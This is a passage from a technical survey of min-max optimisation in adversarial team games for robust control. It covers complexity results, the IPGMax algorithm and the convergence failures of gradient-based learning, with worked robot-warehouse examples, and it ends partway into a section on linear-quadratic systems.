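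The construction gives each side a group of variables for every node of the circuit. A node has the value 0 if the two groups are close together and 1 if they are far apart. When the circuit requires a 1, the payoffs drive the groups apart unless they are at a resting point of the force field. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a point exists, so this exception is unavoidable, but finding one is PPAD-hard. Any solution of the min-max problem therefore contains either a consistent set of circuit values or a node whose groups failed to separate, which gives a resting point.

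A node's variables also affect the gates that read it, and those gates disturb the node's incentives. To handle this, Bernasconi and Castiglioni make many copies of each variable and add a different correction to each copy. The disturbance grows only with the logarithm of the number of copies, so with enough copies the corrections cover the disturbance's whole range and at least one copy gets almost the right correction.

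To turn this into a game between two teams of two, Anagnostides and colleagues had to change the function in three ways.

- **Squares.** A player's own probabilities enter its expected payoff only linearly, so a squared distance $(x-y)^2$ cannot appear. They replace it with $(x-y)(x'-y')$, where $x'$ and $y'$ are copies that side bets keep equal to the originals.
- **Triple products.** The function then contains products of three variables from one side, which would require a third team member. Algebra reduces these products to cubes, and straight lines approximate the cubes. For example, take the tangents to $x^3$ at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. At $x=0.63$ the highest tangent gives 0.248, against a true value of 0.250. An extra variable selects the tangent.
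- **Many variables.** Each of the four players holds a large block of variables inside one mixed strategy, and a further side game makes the players spread their probability almost evenly over the blocks.

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same conclusion in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*. The problem is PPAD-hard even for quadratic functions in which each variable appears in at most three terms, but it is easy for linear functions.

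These theorems concern the hardest games of each kind. The construction by Anagnostides and colleagues uses $n^{16}$ copies of each variable for a force field in $n$ dimensions, and no robot team resembles it. The theorems rule out a method that is fast on every game, but a particular warehouse problem may still be easy.

### IPGMax

Robust control usually has a single adversary, and for this case there is an algorithm with a guarantee, Independent Policy GradientMax (IPGMax). Kalogiannis and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for adversarial team Markov games, their name for the stochastic games between a team and one adversary described earlier. Such a game is Shapley's game when the team has one member, and a purely cooperative problem when the adversary has only one action.

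1. Each member starts with any policy.
2. The adversary computes its best reply to the team's current policies, which is an ordinary Markov decision process.
3. Each member calculates how the team's return changes with its own action probabilities while everyone else's policy stays fixed. It takes a small step in the direction that raises the return, and then moves to the nearest valid set of probabilities.
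4. The players repeat steps 2 and 3 a number of times proportional to $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer accepts.
5. The designer picks one of the team policies visited along the way at random. Picking several, and keeping the best, makes a bad draw unlikely.
6. A linear program finds the adversary's final policy.

In the two-bridges game, suppose both robots start by going north 60% of the time, and each changes its probability of going north by one tenth of the slope of the return.

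| Round | Probability of going north | Adversary closes | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | North | 0.160 |
| 1 | 0.560 | North | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0.516 | North | 0.234 |
| 3 | 0.468 | South | 0.219 |
| 4 | 0.514 | North | 0.236 |
| 5 | 0.466 | South | 0.217 |

The robots' probabilities soon oscillate around one half, where the guarantee is $\tfrac14$, and smaller steps narrow the oscillation. The adversary's replies never settle. In every round it closes one bridge with certainty, and if it kept closing the same one, the robots would take the other. Its last reply is therefore usually not part of an equilibrium, which is why the linear program in step 6 is necessary.

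The result also depends on the starting policy. If both robots begin by always going north, the slope is zero and they stay there with a guarantee of zero. A poor policy can also be an approximate equilibrium. If both go north 99% of the time and the adversary closes the north bridge, they succeed once in 10,000 trips, but neither robot alone can raise the rate above 1%, so the policy is an equilibrium with an error below 0.01. A designer can run IPGMax from many starting policies and keep the resulting policy with the highest guarantee. The guarantee is easy to compute for any fixed policy, but no efficient method is known that always finds the best policy.

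The running time is polynomial in the number of states, the sum of all players' action counts, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/\varepsilon$. This avoids the dependence on the product of the action counts, sometimes called the curse of multiagency, but the running time still depends on the number of joint states. The bound also assumes that the designer can compute expected rewards and transitions under independent policies without summing over all ten million joint actions. Whether this is possible depends on the structure of the problem. IPGMax still works if the members' rewards differ, as long as one common function tracks how each member's return changes when that member alone changes its policy.

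### From a team policy to an equilibrium

In IPGMax, the team increases its guaranteed value $\phi(x)=\min_{\sigma}V(x,\sigma)$, where $x$ now stands for all the members' policies together. This function has kinks where the adversary's best reply switches, as in the bridge game when both robots go north half the time. The slope there jumps from positive to negative without passing through zero, so a small slope cannot be the test for whether the team has reached a local maximum.

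Kalogiannis and colleagues use a different test. From the current policy $x$, find the policy $\tilde x$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tilde x)-\ell\,\lVert \tilde x-x\rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ bounds how fast the slopes of $V$ can change. If $\tilde x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, nearby changes have almost nothing to offer, and $x$ is nearly stationary. The maximum itself, known as the Moreau envelope, is a smooth stand-in for the guarantee. For one-shot games, Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, proved that a closely related algorithm raises it by an amount of order $\varepsilon^4$ in every round until it reaches an approximate equilibrium. Since payoffs are bounded, the number of rounds is at most of order $1/\varepsilon^4$. The envelope is also the rising score that places the problem in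 PLS, and therefore in CLS.

The remaining step is to find an adversary policy that completes the equilibrium. In a one-shot game with $n$ members and a nearly stationary team policy $\hat x$, the linear program is

$$\min_{\sigma,z}\;\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i\ge\sum_b\sigma(b)\,V(a,\hat x_{-i},b)\ \text{ for every member } i \text{ and action } a.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the adversary's mixed strategy and $z_i$ is the highest payoff that member $i$ could get by changing only its own action. For ten robots with five moves each, the program has only fifty such constraints.

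The proof compares the $z_i$ with the team's current guarantee $u$. No $z_i$ can be below $u$, because a member who changes nothing gets at least $u$. By linear programming duality, the smallest sum of the $z_i$ equals the highest total that the members could secure if the gains from their separate changes added up. As in Iimura's proof for team-maxmin policies, a total well above $nu$ would let the members raise the guarantee by a small joint step, so $\hat x$ would not be nearly stationary. The sum is therefore at most slightly above $nu$, and since each of the $n$ terms is at least $u$, each is at most slightly above $u$. So no member gains much by changing alone, and the adversary has nearly its best reply. In the bridge game, the program returns an even split between the bridges and $z_1=z_2=\tfrac14$.

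Gradient steps can reach a nearly stationary policy, whereas von Stengel and Koller's theorem needed a team-maxmin one.

In a stochastic game, the adversary's choice in one state affects which states come next, and the constraints contain products of policies and future values. Kalogiannis and colleagues deal with this using Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each constraint limits the solution. Problems of this kind don't always have such multipliers, so the researchers first prove that they exist here. The multiplier for a state and an adversary action reflects how often the adversary visits that state and takes that action. Dividing each multiplier by the total for its state gives the adversary's policy. Because IPGMax finds the stationary point only approximately, the constraints are slightly relaxed in the program used to find the multipliers.

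### Learning the equilibrium from samples

The linear program needs every reward and transition probability that the adversary faces, so IPGMax cannot learn from experience alone. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) removes the need for the linear program by changing the adversary's objective. Let $\lambda(s,b)$ be the expected discounted number of times the adversary takes action $b$ in state $s$. The adversary's return is linear in $\lambda$, and the new objective subtracts a penalty $\tfrac{\nu}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$ with a small $\nu$. In effect, the penalty reduces the adversary's reward for the state-action pairs it already visits most.

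The adversary now has exactly one best reply, and that reply changes gradually when the team changes. In the bridge game, if the robots go north with probabilities $x$ and $y$, the adversary closes the north bridge with probability

$$\tfrac12+\frac{x+y-1}{2\nu},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With $\nu=0.1$ and both robots going north 51% of the time, the probability is 0.6, where the original adversary would close the north bridge for certain. The same step size as before then takes the robots from 0.51 to 0.501 instead of past the middle to 0.461. The adversary's reply at the end of learning is already close to its equilibrium policy, so no linear program has to repair it.

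In each round, the adversary first plays many trial runs against the fixed team, counts how often it visits each state and action, and improves its penalised return by gradient steps. Each team member then estimates its own gradient from further trial runs, using only the states and its own rewards and actions. The members cannot account for the penalty because they cannot observe the adversary's actions, but a small $\nu$ keeps this error small. A smaller $\nu$ also brings the adversary closer to the true worst case, but requires smaller steps. At $\nu=0.01$, the robots in the example would again overshoot to 0.461.

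The number of samples is polynomial in the same quantities as before and in two new ones: how far the distribution of states the players visit is from the starting distribution, and the inverse of the smallest starting probability of any state. That inverse is at least the number of states, so the method remains impractical for large joint state spaces. The players must also take turns, with the adversary learning a near-best reply while the team waits. A real payload or motor does not take turns in this way, so a designer who uses the method for robust control has to run it in a simulator. Learning rules in which both sides move at once are simpler but can cycle, as the next section explains.

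### How much precision the designer needs

IPGMax runs in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. This is consistent with the problem being CLS-hard, because the hardness result concerns algorithms whose running time is polynomial in the number of digits of $\varepsilon$. IPGMax needs a number of rounds of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the work by 10,000, whereas a linear program needs only a modest amount of extra work per digit. Unless CLS lies within P, no algorithm for independent teams can match this scaling in every game.

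This matters little for most control problems. A designer who estimates transition probabilities from a hundred trials gains nothing from an equilibrium accurate to fifty digits, and an error of 1% of the return may be acceptable. The number of joint states and the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$ are more serious obstacles.

The result for two against two is stronger because the problem stays PPAD-hard even when $\varepsilon$ is one over a polynomial in the size of the game. No algorithm can therefore solve it in time polynomial in the size and in $1/\varepsilon$ unless P contains PPAD. Anagnostides and colleagues leave one case open, where the number of players is fixed and $\varepsilon$ is a constant, say 0.1, regardless of the game's size.

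Some limits hold without unproven assumptions about complexity classes, for algorithms that learn about the function only by evaluating it and its slope at chosen points. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) establishes that the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For the smallest case, with one variable on each side, Kalavasis and colleagues showed that any deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$ evaluations on some functions to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. A million times more accuracy therefore requires at least about a thousand times more evaluations. Even this two-variable problem is CLS-hard when the algorithm is given a program that computes the function.

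### One adversary or several

A designer could assign separate adversaries to wind, payload and sensor faults, or let one adversary choose all three. Using one adversary keeps the problem in the easier class. It also preserves the meaning of the answer, as a variant of the bridge game shows.

Suppose two saboteurs replace the adversary, and a bridge closes only if both of them go to it. If all four players choose bridges by separate coin tosses, each bridge is closed a quarter of the time, the robots succeed with probability $\tfrac38$, and no player gains by changing alone. But if the saboteurs agree to meet at the north bridge while the robots keep tossing coins, the success rate falls to $\tfrac14$. Against one adversary, the robots' equilibrium strategies always guarantee at least the equilibrium value, but against two they may not.

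The linear program fails for the same reason. It treats the saboteurs as one player and returns a mixture of "both north" and "both south", which saboteurs who randomize independently cannot play.

Merging several adversaries into one does not lower the guarantee of any team policy. The worst response to a fixed policy can be deterministic, so separate adversaries who observe the same state could carry it out too. However, merging increases the number of actions the adversary can choose from. With ten sources of error and five settings each, a single adversary has 9,765,625 actions, and the running time of IPGMax grows with that number.

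Separate adversaries do not make an equilibrium harder to find when their effects add up, for example if each robot's headwind drains only that robot's battery and the team's objective is to minimize the total charge used. The designer can then find the worst setting of each source of uncertainty separately, without checking combinations. According to Bernasconi and colleagues' survey of earlier results, finding an equilibrium is still CLS-complete when the adversaries do not interact. This result covers one-shot games whose payoffs are sums over pairs of players. In a stochastic game, headwinds that add up within one step can still interact later, if two weak batteries together cause a failure that neither would cause alone.

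## Gradient learning and its failures to converge

In IPGMax, the adversary computes a complete best reply after every small step by the team. Most practical training instead uses gradient descent-ascent, in which both sides learn at once. At each step, the team changes its policy slightly in the direction that raises its return, and the adversary changes its own slightly in the direction that lowers it. Each step needs only two gradients, which can be estimated from simulated runs, so the method can also be used with policies too large to store as tables. But it moves away from the solution even in the simplest game with an opponent.

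### A spiral away from the solution

Let the team choose a number $x$ and the adversary a number $y$, and let the team receive $xy$. The saddle point is $x=y=0$, since neither side can change the payoff while the other plays zero. With step size $\eta$, the updates are

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,x_t .$$

The combined move is always at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so by Pythagoras the squared distance grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step. With $\eta=0.1$ and a start at $(1,0)$, the distance is $1.01^{50}\approx1.64$ after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000. A smaller step only delays the growth. At $\eta=0.01$, the distance takes about 10,000 steps to reach 1.64. *A Robust Framework for Analyzing Gradient-Based Dynamics in Bilinear Games* (2020) notes that this game diverges at every learning rate, from every starting point except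 the solution.

The warehouse game has the same structure. If the robots go north with probability $\tfrac12+u$ and the machine is in the south with probability $\tfrac12+v$, the success rate is $\tfrac12+2uv$. Suppose the robots start by going north 60% of the time, the machine starts with an even split, and both sides use a step size of 0.05. The swings widen for more than 300 steps, until the probabilities reach 0 and 1. From then on the robots alternate between always going north and always going south, about once every 60 steps, and their guaranteed success rate swings between one half and zero.

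If the adversary updates after the team, using the team's new $x$, the spiral becomes a closed orbit. From $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, the distance from the origin always stays between 0.98 and 1.03, so the point neither diverges nor converges.

### Averages and last iterates

Because the spiral surrounds the solution, the average of its first 100 points is 0.26 from the solution, while the 100th point is 1.64 away. There is a general reason for this in matrix games.

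A player's regret is the extra payoff that the best single strategy, chosen with hindsight, would have earned over $T$ rounds. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the two sides' mixed strategies in round $t$, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages. When one adds the two regrets, the payoffs actually earned cancel, which leaves

$$\frac{\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{team}}+\mathrm{Regret}_{\text{adversary}}}{T}=\max_x\,x^{\top}M\bar y-\min_y\,\bar x^{\top}My .$$

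The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average strategies, the total that the two sides could gain by switching to best replies. It is zero only at a saddle point. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard consequence for gradient descent-ascent. If the strategies are bounded and the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the exploitability of the average shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$. With alternating updates it shrinks as $1/T$, according to *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025).

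A designer usually deploys the last iterate, the policy that training ends with. Averaging policies is easy when they are stored as tables of probabilities. For neural networks, Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average at all, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their behaviour. The designer could instead store many intermediate policies and draw one at random for each mission, with every robot loading the same one. But the chosen policy might be as simple as "always go north", and an adversary that recognised it during the mission could exploit it.

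Some last-iterate guarantees are weaker than they sound. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that any method can output its average at step $T$ and call that the last iterate. They therefore ask for an "any-time" guarantee, which must hold at every step even when the stopping time is not known in advance.

### Why stochastic games are harder

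The regret argument relies on payoffs that are linear in each side's strategy. In a stochastic game they are not. Take the variant of the warehouse in which a delivery through the south corridor ends the day. If the robots go north with probability $x$ and the machine guards the north with probability $q$, the value at the depot is

$$v=\frac{2\,(x+q-2xq)}{1+q\,(1-x)} .$$

| Machine in the north | Robots always south | Robots toss a coin | Robots always north | Midpoint of the two extremes |
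|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 0.46 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| 80% of the time | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Averaging would work only if the coin toss returned at least the midpoint in both rows, but in the top row it returns less. The return is therefore not concave in the team's policy, and in general it is not convex in the adversary's policy either.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, study this kind of ratio, which von Neumann introduced in 1945. Most last-iterate proofs for nonconvex problems require that the players' gradients never point away from the solution, and they show that this ratio can violate that condition. Still, in each row of the table the return only rises or only falls as $x$ increases, so a player learning alone faces no inferior local optima. They prove a more general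 result for two-player games, that a policy is close to a best reply if small changes cannot improve it, provided the starting distribution covers the states that matter.

Each learner's environment also changes as the opponent learns, because the probabilities of the next state depend on the opponent's policy. Robots that train while the machine guards the north 30% of the time learn to go north. If the machine then guards the north 80% of the time, going north earns 0.40 while going south would earn 0.89, so the robots' old experience misleads them. Anne Condon showed in 1990 that two players can cycle forever if each keeps computing a best reply to the other's latest policy. The process converges if one player uses policy iteration while the other plays a best reply each time.

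### Different learning speeds

A designer can imitate Condon's convergent case by giving the adversary much larger steps than the team. Suppose the adversary's step in the warehouse is 10,000 times the robots'. Whenever the robots favour one corridor, the adversary guards it before they drift far. For small steps, the robots' probability of going north strays from one half by at most about half the square root of the ratio of their step to the adversary's. Here that is 0.005, so the probability stays between 49.5% and 50.5%, while the adversary keeps swinging from one corridor to the other.

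For two-player stochastic games, Daskalakis and colleagues prove that such unequal step sizes work when both players learn only from their own actions and rewards. To reach error $\epsilon$, the slow player's step is proportional to $\epsilon^{10.5}$ and the fast player's to $\epsilon^{6}$. Ignoring constants, the fast player's step is about 30,000 times larger at $\epsilon=0.1$. The number of episodes is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game. The guarantee covers only the slow player, so in robust control the team should be the slow player. It also applies to the average quality of the policies visited, so a randomly chosen policy is good in expectation but the last one may not be.

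In the extreme case, the adversary computes an exact best reply in every round, as in IPGMax, so the team performs gradient ascent on its guaranteed value.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic gradient descent-ascent gives both players equal steps and replaces the current slope with a prediction of the next one. It assumes that the slope will change by as much as it did last time. In the $xy$ game the team's slope is $y$, so the updates become

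$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,(2y_t-y_{t-1}),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta\,(2x_t-x_{t-1}).$$

The slopes turn steadily around the spiral, and the prediction tilts each move inwards. With $\eta=0.1$ and an ordinary first step from $(1,0)$, the second point is $(0.98,-0.2)$ instead of $(0.99,-0.2)$. These small corrections accumulate. Extragradient has a similar effect. It takes a trial step, measures the slopes there, and uses them to move from the original point.

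| Method | Distance after 100 steps | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient steps | 1.64 | 12.0 | 145 |
| Alternating gradient steps | 0.98–1.03 | 0.98–1.03 | 0.98–1.03 |
| Optimistic steps | 0.61 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |
| Extragradient | 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.0069 |

Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues proved that the last iterate of optimistic updates converges in bilinear games like this one, where the payoff is linear in each side's choice and the choices are unbounded. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this to exponential convergence. Its recommended step size for the $xy$ game, about 0.35, cuts the distance from equilibrium to about 0.0004 in 100 steps.

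Convergence is slower in the worst case when the strategies are probabilities. According to the survey by Cai and colleagues, both methods then have a tight last-iterate rate of $1/\sqrt T$, which improves to $1/T$ with an added pull towards the starting point. An optimistic version of multiplicative weights, which multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with its payoff, converges quickly on average, but its last iterate can converge arbitrarily slowly.

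Cai and colleagues fix this by having each player play the running average of the strategies its algorithm proposes. Because payoffs are linear, each player can use the observed payoffs to compute what its algorithm would have seen without the averaging. The last iterate is then the average itself, and its error after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\log d/T$, where $d$ is the larger number of actions. For a team with ten million joint actions, $\log d$ is only about 16. The method does not carry over to the ratio game above, where payoffs are not linear.

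### Entropy regularisation

Another remedy pays each player a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy of its action probabilities. In Reddi, Tölle and colleagues' *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023), the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\sigma}\;\Big[V(\pi,\sigma)+\tau_{\text{team}}\,H(\pi)-\tau_{\text{adv}}\,H(\sigma)\Big],$$

where $V$ is the return, $H$ is entropy, and $\pi$ and $\sigma$ are the policies of the team and the adversary. The numbers $\tau_{\text{team}}$ and $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ are temperatures. The solution is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each side chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\text{payoff}/\text{temperature}}$. A player's best reply then changes gradually with the opponent's policy instead of jumping.

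The bonus also changes the solution. Suppose a delivery through the north corridor is worth 3 and one through the south is worth 1. The robots should go north a quarter of the time, which guarantees an expected value of 0.75. With equal temperatures on both sides, they do the following instead.

| Temperature | Robots go north | Guaranteed reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 28% | 0.72 |
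| 0.01 | 25.3% | 0.747 |

In matrix games, standard gradient methods reduce the distance to the regularised solution by a fixed proportion per step. With a temperature proportional to the acceptable error $\varepsilon$, they need about $\tfrac1\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon$ steps to solve the original game to within that error. But the designer must set the temperature for a known training length. Cai and colleagues report that lowering it gradually gives a guarantee that holds at any time, though the error bound shrinks more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps.

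Reddi and colleagues lower only the adversary's temperature, so the protagonist first trains against an adversary that acts at random and becomes more purposeful as the protagonist improves. They do not prove convergence for neural networks. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes a similar gap for magnetic mirror descent, a popular method that pulls each policy towards a reference policy. With a fixed pull, the method converges to a quantal response equilibrium, so some exploitability always remains. There is no known convergence result for a pull that gradually weakens.

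### Stackelberg updates

In a Stackelberg update the team takes into account that the adversary will react. Huang and colleagues give the team, with parameters $\theta$, the total derivative of its return $f$:

$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi^*}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi},$$

where $\psi$ stands for the adversary's parameters and $\psi^*(\theta)$ for its best reply. The slope of $\psi^*$ comes from second derivatives of the adversary's objective. In the $xy$ game the payoff has no curvature in $y$, so this calculation would divide by zero. Huang and colleagues add a damping constant $\lambda$, and the team's slope becomes $y-x/\lambda$. The new term pulls $x$ straight towards zero. With $\lambda=1$ and a step of 0.1 for both players, the distance from the solution falls to about 0.01 after 100 steps, far lower than optimistic updates achieve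 with the same step. As $\lambda$ grows, the term fades and the update turns back into ordinary gradient ascent.

If the game is exactly zero-sum and the adversary has already reached a smooth best reply, small changes in $\psi$ do not affect $f$ to first order, and the extra term vanishes. The term helps while the adversary lags behind. The method is guaranteed to converge only if it starts close enough to a point that satisfies the conditions for a Stackelberg solution among nearby policies. The second derivatives also take a lot of computation. A network with 100,000 weights has ten billion of them, so large policies need approximations.

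### Learning from one's own payoffs

The rates for optimistic and regularised updates mostly assume exact gradients. With bandit feedback, each player sees only the payoff of the action it took and not the opponent's action. Fiegel and colleagues proved that in this setting, no method in which the players learn independently can guarantee a typical last-iterate error better than order $T^{-1/4}$, although the average iterate can reach order $T^{-1/2}$. At these rates, cutting the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many rounds for the last iterate and 100 times as many for the average.

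Last-iterate convergence is slow because the robots learn little from their rewards near the equilibrium. If the machine splits its time evenly between two equally valuable corridors, the robots earn the same in both and cannot tell from their rewards which policy is safe. They would learn more if the machine kept deviating from the even split, but its deviations must shrink for the last iterate to converge. Fiegel and colleagues note that this limit disappears if players can see each other's actions. In robust control the designer usually runs the adversary in a simulator and can record its actions, so this particular slowdown is avoidable.

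*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, October 2026) reached the $t^{-1/4}$ rate for stochastic games. The best earlier any-time rate was slightly worse than $t^{-1/9}$. To deal with the moving environment, the algorithm freezes its estimates of future values until play has visited every state, so that each state's policy gets at least one update against a stable target. It then changes the estimates by a small, capped amount. If the opponent's policy settles down, the learner approaches the best reply to it, which is useful when the "opponent" is a real payload that never adapts.

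Zhang's guarantee requires that play reaches every state from every other within a bounded expected time under all policies. This condition fails if a team can drop its load for good. In the simplified form of the bound, the number of rounds also grows as the ninth power of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a factor of a billion at $\gamma=0.9$.

### Other objectives and more players

Some tasks have goals that are not sums of rewards, such as spreading a patrol evenly over an area. In a convex Markov game, a player's objective can be any concave function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. No Bellman equation holds for such objectives, so dynamic programming does not apply. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) contains the first proof that independent gradient methods find an equilibrium in the two-player zero-sum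 case. The method penalises the maximising player's squared visit frequencies, much like the penalty that smoothed the adversary's replies in the sample-based version of IPGMax. The players then alternate steps of very different sizes, or one completes an inner loop of learning before the other moves. The numbers of iterations and samples are polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the inverse of the error.

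With more than two players, fast last-iterate results need special structure. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) considers players on a network whose rewards are sums of two-player terms and add up to zero overall, and whose transitions split into separate contributions from individual players. Its method combines optimism with entropy bonuses and brings the last iterate within $\epsilon$ of equilibrium in about $N^2H^3\log A/\epsilon$ iterations, up to logarithmic factors, for $N$ players, $H$ time steps and $A$ actions each. For ten robots, one adversary and 20 steps, $N^2H^3$ is nearly a million. All players must know the full model and see one another's current policies. The result covers only finite-horizon problems, because finding stationary equilibria in the infinite-horizon version is PPAD-hard.

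The two-bridges game falls outside this class because its payoff depends jointly on both robots and the adversary, in a way that no sum of two-player terms can express.

### Why teams defeat these remedies

*Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (Kalogiannis, Panageas and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2021) tested the remedies on matching pennies between two teams of two. Each player independently picks heads or tails, and a team agrees if its members make the same choice. If both teams agree, they play ordinary matching pennies for a stake of 1. If only one team agrees, it wins $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. If neither agrees, nobody wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to toss fair coins.

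To see what goes wrong, write $a_1$ and $a_2$ for the amounts by which the first team's probabilities of heads exceed one half, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the second team's. The first team's expected payoff is

$$(a_1+a_2)(b_1+b_2)+2\omega\,(a_1a_2-b_1b_2).$$

The first term is the $xy$ game again and makes the players circle the equilibrium. The second comes from the reward for agreeing. If one player leans towards heads, its teammate gains by leaning the same way, which strengthens the first player's incentive. This pushes the teams away from the fair coins even with infinitely small steps, whereas the outward drift in the $xy$ game came only from the finite step size.

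Optimism and extragradient correct the drift but are too weak to overcome the push. With $\omega=\tfrac12$ and a step of 0.1, a small joint lean grows by about 11.8% per step under plain gradient descent-ascent, 9.8% under optimistic updates and 9.7% under extragradient. Kalogiannis and colleagues proved that, for small enough steps, these three methods, as well as optimistic multiplicative weights, converge with probability zero from a random starting point.

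The problem remains with a single adversary. In the two-bridges game, the same calculation with a step of 0.1 gives growth of 5.8% per step for simultaneous updates and 4.5% for optimistic ones. IPGMax works despite this because it requires only one of the policies it visits to be good, even if the process does not converge.

Averaging also failed in experiments on a variant of the game with slightly different payoffs, where the averages under all four methods settled at points that were not Nash equilibria. Methods with low regret lead only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint recommendation that no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore. Teammates may need a shared source of randomness to carry it out.

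Kalogiannis and colleagues propose a stabiliser from control engineering. Each player keeps a slowly moving estimate of where its policy will settle and adds a term that pulls the policy towards that estimate. The pull must be strong enough to stop the growth but weak enough that the policy doesn't just follow the estimate as it drifts. For the game above with $\omega=\tfrac12$, its strength must lie between 1 and 5, and 1.1 worked in their experiments. The proof covers only starting points near the equilibrium, and the right range depends on the payoffs' second derivatives there, which the designer does not know in advance.

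In one-shot games, a team can avoid this difficulty by drawing its joint actions using shared randomness hidden from the adversary. The team's payoff is then linear in the probabilities of the joint actions, so the self-reinforcing term disappears and the two-player guarantees apply again. However, the team then needs a policy over all joint actions.

### What survives with neural networks

A neural network maps its weights to action probabilities, and the game maps those probabilities to a return, so the return is a nonlinear function of the weights even in matching pennies. As a result, the max-min and min-max values can differ even for a single controller, as Huang and colleagues point out, and training can stop at points that are not solutions to the game.

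*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The team chooses $\theta$ to maximise $\theta^2\omega^2-\theta\omega$, and the adversary chooses $\omega$ to minimise it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$, with value 0. From $(1,1)$, gradient learning with very small steps moves along a circle and stops at about $(1.37,\,0.37)$, where the payoff is $-\tfrac14$. Both players' gradients are zero there, but the team's $\theta$ is the worst possible reply to the adversary's $\omega$, and choosing $\theta=0$ would earn 0. Extragradient stops at the same point. Adding random noise to the updates, as the paper proposes, lets the learners escape.

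A game is "hidden" if it is simple in the players' outputs but not in their weights. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that gradient descent-ascent can cycle, diverge or reach meaningless equilibria even when the hidden game is bilinear. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) shows that gradient descent-ascent strongly favours the true solution over other resting points when the hidden game has real curvature, convex for one player and concave for the other. *Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (2023) corrects each gradient for how weights affect outputs. It proves an averaged rate of $1/\sqrt t$ if each player can move every one of its outputs by changing its weights. Without this condition, false equilibria can appear.

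| Guarantee | What the proof relies on | With neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Averages approach a saddle point | Payoffs linear in the strategies | Fails for averaged weights |
| A slow team gets close to its robust value | A table of probabilities, so that no false peaks exist | No longer follows |
| Optimistic steps and extragradient converge | Bilinear or convex-concave payoffs | Can stop at false solutions |
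| Regularised play converges to a quantal response equilibrium | Steps taken directly on action probabilities | No proof for deep networks |
| Stackelberg updates converge | Smoothness and a start near a solution | Still holds, but only locally |
| Corrected gradients converge in hidden games | Every output adjustable through the weights | Holds if the network meets the condition |

Gradient learning works better in practice than this table suggests, at least with two players. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained neural policies more than 7,000 times on five large games with hidden information and computed exactly how exploitable each trained policy was. More complex methods designed to guarantee convergence, including ones that train against a growing collection of past opponents, did no better than generic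 policy-gradient methods. Those experiments had one learner on each side, so they do not test the self-reinforcing term that makes independent teammates drift away from their equilibrium.

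## Linear systems and very large teams

Gradient methods have stronger guarantees when the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic. Each side's best policy is then a matrix multiplied by the state, so the designer needs no table of joint states. Control engineers built much of robust control on this case, which also extends to teams so large that each agent can treat the others as an average. Engineers usually minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so in this section the team minimises the cost and the adversary maximises it.

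### A disturbance that pays for its energy

The state $x_t$ is a list of numbers, such as the positions and velocities of all the robots. It changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the team's control and $w_t$ is the disturbance. The team's cost over $T$ steps is

$$C=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t\big)+x_T^{\top}Q_Tx_T,$$

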